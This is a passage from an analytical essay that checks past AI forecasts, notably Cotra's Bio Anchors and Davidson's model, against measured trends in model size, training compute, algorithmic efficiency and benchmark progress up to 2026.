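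In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that running models accounts for 90 percent of all machine-learning computation, and noted that developers might therefore want smaller models. But they concluded that this was probably not an important engineering concern, because papers from the time rarely described how developers ran their models. That was weak evidence, since their paper came out four months before ChatGPT, when most of those models were research projects with few users.

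### Sparse models

Developers can also add parameters without adding much computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The computer must store all the parameters, but it skips the experts the router didn't pick. For such sparse models, N in the training formula is the number of active parameters, those used for each token.

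According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If all the parameters had been active, it would have taken about 18 times as much.

The best-documented very large model of 2026 is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot (月之暗面) released in July. 华尔街见闻's article on its training, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, lists 2.78 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, puts K3 at about three times the size of K2.5, an earlier model in the series. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's release.

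| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training FLOP (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
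| GPT-4 (2023), estimate | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 46 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

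The GPT-4 figures come from a 2023 leak that OpenAI has not confirmed. They match Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, but this isn't independent confirmation if Epoch's estimate is based on the same leak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the largest model of 2026 may be much bigger than K3.

Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it trained K3 on, but with K3's number of active parameters, every 10 trillion tokens take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to use as much computation as GPT-4, and 800 trillion to match Grok 4, which is far more than any developer has reported using. Although K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, its training run is still very unlikely to be among the largest.

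It isn't clear how the rule of 20 applies to sparse models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall. The second number is close to 20, but the Chinchilla experiments used dense models, so they don't imply that it should be. Hoffmann and colleagues cited evidence that the advantage of sparse models shrinks as models get very large, but they added that the study behind it had kept the amount of data fixed and might have underestimated the benefit. Their caution seems justified, given K3 and DeepSeek-V3.

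Sparse models do less computation per parameter than dense ones. In Bio Anchors, Cotra expected researchers to look for designs that do more, since models with fewer parameters need less data. Her range started at 1 operation per parameter for each input, but K3 performs fewer than 0.1, because it doesn't use most of its parameters for any given token. Cotra knew of sparse models and mentioned one, but her estimate of model size assumes a dense network's ratio of computation to parameters. For a model like K3, it is unclear whether P in the formula should be the total or the active number of parameters, and in K3 the two differ by a factor of 27.

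### Size and compute as measures of ability

Parameter counts have been a poor measure of AI progress since 2021. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG but is far more capable. Even K3 has less than a hundredth of the parameters that Cotra's formula gives for a transformative model, and its active parameters are about a three-thousandth of that figure.

Training compute tracks performance better than model size does. Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 8B were trained with similar amounts of compute, and both answer about 67 percent of the MMLU questions, although Chinchilla is nine times larger. The match is partly luck, because Meta had two more years of improvements in data and methods but used much of the benefit to make the model small. GPT-3 is 22 times larger than Llama 3.1 8B, but it was trained with less than half the compute and scored far lower.

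Forecasters who compare models by training compute alone can also be off by a factor of ten or more when the models' designs differ. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks after less than a tenth of the training compute. For this reason, Davidson's model uses effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods. It has no separate term for model size, so it was still usable after parameter counts stopped growing.

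The change affected Bio Anchors more, because its data requirement depends on the number of parameters.

### Did Chinchilla raise or lower Cotra's requirement?

Cotra and her critics drew opposite conclusions from Chinchilla because she held the size of the network fixed and they held its ability fixed.

The loss formula gives a rough estimate of both effects. The estimate starts from Cotra's median network, which has 3 × 10^14 parameters and is trained on 22 trillion data points, and treats each data point as a token.

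| Network | Parameters | Data points | Training FLOP (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's median values | 3 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^28 |
| Same size, 20 data points per parameter | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^31 |
| Same loss, 20 data points per parameter | 5.5 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Bio Anchors assumes more operations per data point than this formula does, so only the ratios between the rows matter. The requirement rises about 270-fold if size is held fixed and falls by a factor of 11 if loss is held fixed. Both ratios are very uncertain because the calculation extends the formula to a network thousands of times larger than any in DeepMind's experiments.

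Cotra inferred from the brain that a network of that size would be enough for transformative AI if its developer trained it properly, and Chinchilla showed that proper training required much more data. The critics' simplest argument was that anyone could still train a model the old way, and a new method can't increase the compute an old one needs. But nobody had shown that the old way would produce transformative AI.

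Her other assumption, that the brain has roughly the best balance of size and experience, is harder to defend. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. At one data point a second, that is about three millionths of a data point for each of Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, whereas Chinchilla's ratio is 20. Some readers took this to mean that brains are also far too large for the amount of data they learn from. This has a plausible evolutionary explanation. An animal needs a childhood twice as long to get twice as much experience, and may die before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly requires more food. Computers have neither constraint, so a much smaller network trained on more data might match a person.

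One reader argued the opposite, that the brain is too small for its training data. If evolution counts as part of that training, the brain has had an enormous amount of data, while its weight and energy needs have limited its size. Another reader replied that the genome is tiny compared with what the brain's connections can store, so most of what a person knows must come from experience. That seems right about knowledge, but a small genome could still encode a very good way of learning.

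Brains may also learn more from each experience than today's networks do, since people learn language from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. If so, Chinchilla's ratio, which describes one kind of network trained on internet text, is a poor guide to how much data a brain-sized learner needs. That would undermine both the 270-fold increase and the critics' inference that the brain is too large.

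Two other considerations favor Cotra's side. First, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer examples. If transformative AI has to learn new skills quickly, a large network could be worth the extra compute in a way that its loss on familiar text doesn't show. Second, data may run short. One estimate that readers discussed in 2022 put the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens. It was too low, since Meta used almost five times as much two years later, but the brain-sized network in the second row of the table needs about 400 times as much as Meta used. A developer short of data would have to build a larger model than the one that needs the least compute.

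The critics have the better case on predicting when AI reaches a given level of ability. DeepMind got a more capable model from the same computation, and developers have since kept getting more ability from models far smaller than Cotra's formula requires. The 270-fold increase depends on a parameter count inferred from the brain, which has the least experimental support of any part of the calculation.

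The choice affects the forecast dates. Under Cotra's inputs, the gap between required and affordable computation shrinks by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until about 2040. At that rate, a 270-fold increase in required computation delays transformative AI by about six years, while an 11-fold decrease brings it forward by two to three years.

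## Efficiency gains from better algorithms

Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data was one of many inventions that gave developers more capable models for the same amount of computation. Forecasters need a single rate for all such inventions. Cotra and Davidson expected methods to become roughly 30 percent more efficient each year, but the measured gain was 200 percent a year. Astral Codex Ten attributes the late dates in both models to this input more than any other. Their efficiency forecasts were almost certainly too low, though the 200 percent figure is much less certain than the measurements of chips or spending.

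### From AlexNet to a forecast

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained the six leading open-source image classifiers of 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012, on the ImageNet test. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six models, the computation required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

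The 44-fold figure slightly overstates the gain. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data, but it had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62. If only those 62 passes count, the gain is 30-fold, or 1.6x a year.

Cotra also considered a 2013 review of six fields, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months. She settled on a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, partly because she worried about narrow benchmarks and partly because she thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She gave the longest halving times to the anchors with the lowest computation requirements, since these leave less room for improvement. Hadshar estimates that Cotra reached the 2-year figure by multiplying about 14 months by 1.7.

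Davidson kept a doubling time of 2.5 years and called it conservative, but he wrote in his summary for Open Philanthropy that software efficiency was "already doubling roughly once per year". He used that faster rate to argue that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year. If progress towards AGI is slower than the benchmarks suggest, progress after AGI should also be slower.

The tournament asked how much less computation it would take to match AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' medians imply that the computation needed halves every 1.6 years, somewhat slower than the past trend. Some argued that researchers now cared more about accuracy or bigger models, and others argued that a good classifier needs some minimum of computation. Hadshar multiplied the 1.6 years by 1.7 to allow for a broader target and got 2.7 years, which is well inside Cotra's range.

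### Measurements since 2022

Retraining old models is laborious, so later researchers mostly fitted formulas to published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used the Chinchilla formula but let parameters and data count for more in later models:

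loss = A/(N × e^(nt))^α + B/(D × e^(dt))^β

Here *t* is the time in years, and *n* and *d* are the rates at which developers learned to use parameters and data more efficiently. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up, and the halving time is ln 2/(n + d). The estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year. Epoch AI rounds it to 3x, which corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months.

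Even the slow end of the interval, 1.8x a year, is faster than every forecast. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5x to 64x, according to Anson Ho's 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a broader measure. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and assumed that

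ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained by a single recipe. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their averages, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for *k*, give about 6x a year. The result is very sensitive to *k*, though. Llama 2 alone gives 4x and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x.

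MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16x to 60x a year, for models that reach an ability some earlier model already had. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's output, and estimates usually leave out the compute used to train that stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. The catch-up rate measures how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Cotra and Davidson needed the rate for reaching an ability for the first time, which is probably much lower.

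Ho's own best guess in the newsletter is that efficiency improves 10x a year, counting gains from better data and post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. He adds that this estimate might change from day to day.

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

The 2024 formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result. If developers with better methods use less data, extra data looks less useful than it is, and the formula attributes the improvement to the passing of time. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β, the benefit of more data, is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04, and because they divide by β, their exponential growth rate could be nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce 2.7x a year to about 1.1x, below every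 forecast.

Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction if the developers with the most data also have the best methods. A direct comparison makes such a large overstatement unlikely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI uses this comparison to estimate an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

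Other evidence for 3x is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that seem to agree: the 2024 study, a guess of 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3x from falling prices. The price estimate tracks the cost of running a model with a given benchmark score, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this estimate at 3.2x, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. But a developer can make a model cheaper to run by overtraining it, which takes more training compute, so falling prices can't confirm that training became more efficient.

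*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a much lower figure. It finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. If compute grew 5x a year, that growth took a little over five years, and the shared gain was about 1.5x a year. This excludes methods that developers keep to themselves, and the same study finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others. Cotra and Davidson were forecasting for the leading developer, so a check of their forecasts should include private methods.

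### Gains that grow with computing power

Ho and colleagues extended their trend across 2014 to 2023 and calculated that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient, but they warned that they had not directly observed a gain even half that large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gain by adding up individual improvements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more computation each model then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together gave a 7.9x gain over the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for sparse models, data and tokens brought the total to 76x.

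More of the gain appeared when the experiments used more computation. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smaller runs and 29 times in the larger ones. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023 gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla's rebalancing contributes another factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, which multiply to a total of about 3,400, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing account for 88 percent of the total.

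A simplified calculation shows why this matters. If the avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−p) with an old design and C^(−q) with a new one, where C is training compute, the new design saves a factor proportional to

C^(1 − p/q)

When *q* is larger than *p*, the saving grows as compute increases, even without new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of otherwise unchanged sparse transformers, trained with compute budgets that grow 4.1x a year, would appear to gain 63 percent a year over the LSTM, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage and so shows no progress. The measured rate therefore depends on which older method is used as the baseline.

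Epoch AI notes that the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond those runs. Models also improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale does. Still, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reviewed advances case by case and reached a similar conclusion, finding that the most valuable ones tended to depend on compute.

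*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found such methods because their budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could look for improvements that work at any scale, and progress might slow less than the formula implies.

A public contest gives some idea of that slower kind of progress. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach calculates from the contest records that methods improved 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026 with data and model size fixed, or about 2.2x with better use of data. At 1.6x a year, the gain over seven years is roughly 30-fold, the same as Hernandez and Brown's result when AlexNet's surplus training is excluded. The match is partly luck, since some contest tricks work only on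 small models. Both targets take little computation to reach, so neither test can detect gains that appear only in large training runs.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this improved results on some benchmarks as much as the transformer did, and roughly as much as using ten times the training compute would.

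Effective compute includes only training computation. Suppose a reasoning model writes ten times as much text per answer and matches a model that took ten times as much computation to train. By this measure, methods have become ten times more efficient, but each answer now takes about ten times the computation. The FTM already has a separate term for running a model longer to make up for a smaller training run, so adding the gain to the algorithmic rate as well would count it twice.

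The size of the gain also depends on the model. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have done little for GPT-2 but matters a great deal for models the size of GPT-4 and above. Developers publish too little about the computation used in this stage for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate for it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models. A constant rate fitted to earlier years would not have predicted this acceleration.

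Researchers still disagree on how to account for algorithmic gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites gains of 2x to 6x a year from better algorithms and lists extra computation used when a model answers as a separate source of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from hardware, 2.5x from spending and 3x from algorithms into a single rate of about 10x a year.

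### Where the forecast went wrong

| Source | What the rate covers | Halving time (months) | Growth a year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, forecast | Transformative AI | 24–42 | 1.2x–1.4x | 0.09–0.15 |
| Davidson, forecast | AGI | 30 | 1.3x | 0.12 |
| Superforecasters, forecast | Matching AlexNet, 2024–2030 | 19 | 1.5x | 0.19 |
| Gundlach | Small language model, fixed data | 17 | 1.6x | 0.21 |
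| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 16 | 1.7x | 0.23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, from experiments | 11 | 2.1x | 0.32 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, many models | 9 | 2.5x | 0.40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, prediction error | 8.4 | 2.7x | 0.43 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, benchmarks | 4.6 | 6x | 0.78 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, better data included | 3.6 | 10x | 1.0 |

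Astral Codex Ten argues that AlexNet was too easy a target, on which researchers had already made the simple improvements. The fixed, low target is a likelier explanation for Hernandez and Brown's slower estimate than the field of image recognition, since Erdil and Besiroglu found gains of 2.5x a year on ImageNet. Their interval, 3.6 to 25.4 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's 16, so the two results don't conflict.

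If efficiency improved 2.7x a year, Davidson's rate was too low by 0.31 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Using Hernandez and Brown's result without Davidson's downward adjustment would have reduced the error by 0.11 OOM a year, so the adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and the choice of that result as the reference accounts for the rest. Over five years, Davidson's rate underestimates the total gain by a factor of 35, and the unadjusted rate underestimates it by a factor of about 10. If the true rate is 6x or 10x a year, the choice of reference accounts for an even larger share of the error.

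Cotra's downward adjustment was the easier mistake to avoid. She expected progress on a broad target to be slower than on a narrow one, but the estimates from broad benchmarks are the highest in the table. Developers also train for those benchmarks, however. Her main source also included a faster case, in which the computation needed for the same translation quality fell 61-fold, or about 4x a year, between a 2014 model and the 2017 transformer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* reported an eightfold gain in one year for a game-playing system. These cases were chosen because they were successes, which makes them a poor basis for an average, but they were a reason not to cut the rate further.

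The single multiplier limits how the forecasts can be corrected, though it doesn't explain why they were too low. Cotra's inputs have training compute growing only 1.9x a year after 2025. With an exponent of 0.35, the efficiency gain from scale alone would then be about 1.25x a year instead of 1.63x. Researchers measured 3x while compute was growing much faster than that, so putting 3x into Cotra's model without changing its compute path would probably overcorrect the forecast.

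## Capability forecasts on benchmarks and milestones

Forecasters track computation and algorithms because both make AI more capable. Cotra and Davidson didn't predict test scores or particular achievements, so nobody can compare their models directly with what AI could do in a given year. Other forecasters have made such predictions since 2016. Most underestimated AI in language and mathematics, and some overestimated it in robotics and computer games.

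### MATH and MMLU

Much of the early evidence comes from two benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Computer science students scored between 40 and 90 percent on it, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence. MMLU has multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams. Guessing gives 25 percent, and experts in each subject would get about 90 percent.

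In August 2021, Steinhardt offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH was then 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and a little over 50 percent by June 2025, which struck Steinhardt as surprisingly fast. He reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3 percent, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025. On MMLU, they had expected 57 percent by June 2022, and the best score was 68 percent.

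The forecast for MATH missed partly because of timing. Google's Minerva model set a record of 50.3 percent, and the result came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the score for 2026. Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early, which the closing date can't explain.

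Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have saved his MMLU forecast and about a 10 percent chance that it would have saved his MATH forecast.

The forecasts for the other two benchmarks had smaller errors. AI improved somewhat faster than expected at recognizing actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool it.

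Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The outcomes were 69.6 percent on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4 percent on MMLU, at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that the users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had done about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again. The reasons Steinhardt recorded for his forecasts also held up fairly well. He foresaw most of the improvements that raised the scores but forgot that developers would train larger models on more data.

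### The tournament's results

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast scores for 2024. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 percent, which was barely above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva, and that the experts may have done better only because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts after the discussions, but these were still too low.

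Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
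| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The same general improvement in language models caused all four misses, so they are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

Participants overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general habit of expecting slow progress therefore does not explain why they underestimated AI.

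One forecasting question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### What AI researchers expected

Benchmarks measure only abilities that someone has built a test for. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers about a wider range of achievements. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the first two surveys with what had happened by mid-2023. Some of his results are below, with the year by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success.

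| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached by mid-2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match human staff at telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | No |
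| Beat the best players at StarCraft from video of the screen | 2020 | 2025 | No |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | No |

The 2016 respondents did well. By Alexander's count, they were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. AI progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

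The 2022 survey looks far worse, but a count made in mid-2023 could only find milestones that arrived early. Nine had arrived earlier than the respondents expected. None could have been late yet, because the earliest date in the 2022 answers was 2024.

The respondents expected AI to need until 2027 to win at poker, although it had already done so three years before the survey. They also expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT achieved them about three months after the survey closed.

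Alexander suspects that many respondents didn't have a particular date in mind. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible may say "about six years" whenever anyone asks. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, which is halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away. If Alexander is right, the 2016 survey was accurate partly by luck, because a stock answer of six or seven years happened to be about right for the tasks that language models were about to solve.

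*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. For automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Answers to the question about tasks also varied with its format. Researchers who were asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the answers of those who were asked for probabilities for set years implied 34 years.

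The surveys provide only indirect evidence that early forecasts about driving were too optimistic. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople than those surveyed in 2016, but earlier dates for automating AI research.

### Mathematics in 2026

The largest error among the surveys' dated forecasts was in mathematics. One milestone in the 2023 survey was solving a problem from a list of famous unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave an even chance of this happening within 27 years, by 2050, but it took less than three years.

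On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI had picked up the method from his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, the solution had human input.

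The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is a better case for this milestone than the more famous proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a core algorithm that a model found with no human input, whereas the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's model through much of the Riemann proof. Even a strict judge would find it hard to put the milestone much later than 2026.

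The respondents also expected that by 2045 AI would prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and come up with the theorems as well. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software confirmed, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). But people had posed those questions, so it is less clear that AI has fully met this milestone.

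Researchers also got the order of the milestones wrong. They expected AI to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before it solved a Millennium problem, and no robot is known to have wired one. Alexander had found the same weakness in the 2022 survey, where the predicted order of the milestones had almost no relation to the actual order.

### An unusually early forecaster

A few people did much better than the surveys. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. It put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released two months later. Kokotajlo overestimated how quickly spending would grow, with developers in the story spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model by 2023. He also expected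 AI to reach expert level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta presented a program that played about that well in 2022.

Kokotajlo's story has an impressive record for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. But it is only one story, and people picked it out afterwards because it had aged well. Few people followed language models closely in 2021, and much of his advantage may have come from taking their recent progress seriously. That is encouraging for forecasting in general, but it does not make his later dates reliable.

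### How fast abilities have grown

MATH and MMLU are now of little use for measuring progress because the best models answer nearly every question correctly. METR's time horizon is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has no fixed ceiling in principle, since testers can always look for longer tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled every six months or slightly more.

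Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025. METR put its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours in February 2026, as Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026). If the horizon grew steadily from *h*₁ to *h*₂ between the two releases, then

doubling time = months between releases × log 2 / log(h₂/h₁)

The two models are 2.5 months apart, so their estimates give a doubling time of less than two months. But METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end gives a doubling time of about a year and a half, and the high end gives three weeks. These two models alone therefore provide almost no evidence about whether progress sped up.

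The interval is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had only 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also often guessed how long the longest tasks take people instead of timing them.

Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem. Unlike debugging one program, a project that takes a person several months is usually a collection of smaller jobs. An AI that could reliably do two weeks of work might be able to manage such a project by splitting it up, and its measured horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because someone has to split the project well and keep all of it in mind.

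Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, so it doesn't depend on any single set of tasks. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Other models have gained 6 points a year. Over the 26 months to November 2026, those rates add up to about 30 and 13 points.

The comparison probably overstates what reasoning added, since developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models and might otherwise have improved non-reasoning models faster. Still, a forecaster who correctly measured the pace of progress in 2023 and extrapolated from it would have predicted too little progress. The index's points have no natural meaning, but a January 2026 estimate by Cotra helps show their size. The best score was then 154, and she estimated that a model scoring 169 would solve about 85 percent of the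 problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

### Do forecasters always expect too little?

A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster AI progress than occurred, according to a review by Open Philanthropy.

Forecasts from the end of 2024 are too recent to score here, but they help show whether the bias lasted. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people who followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

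| Quantity, end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
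| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

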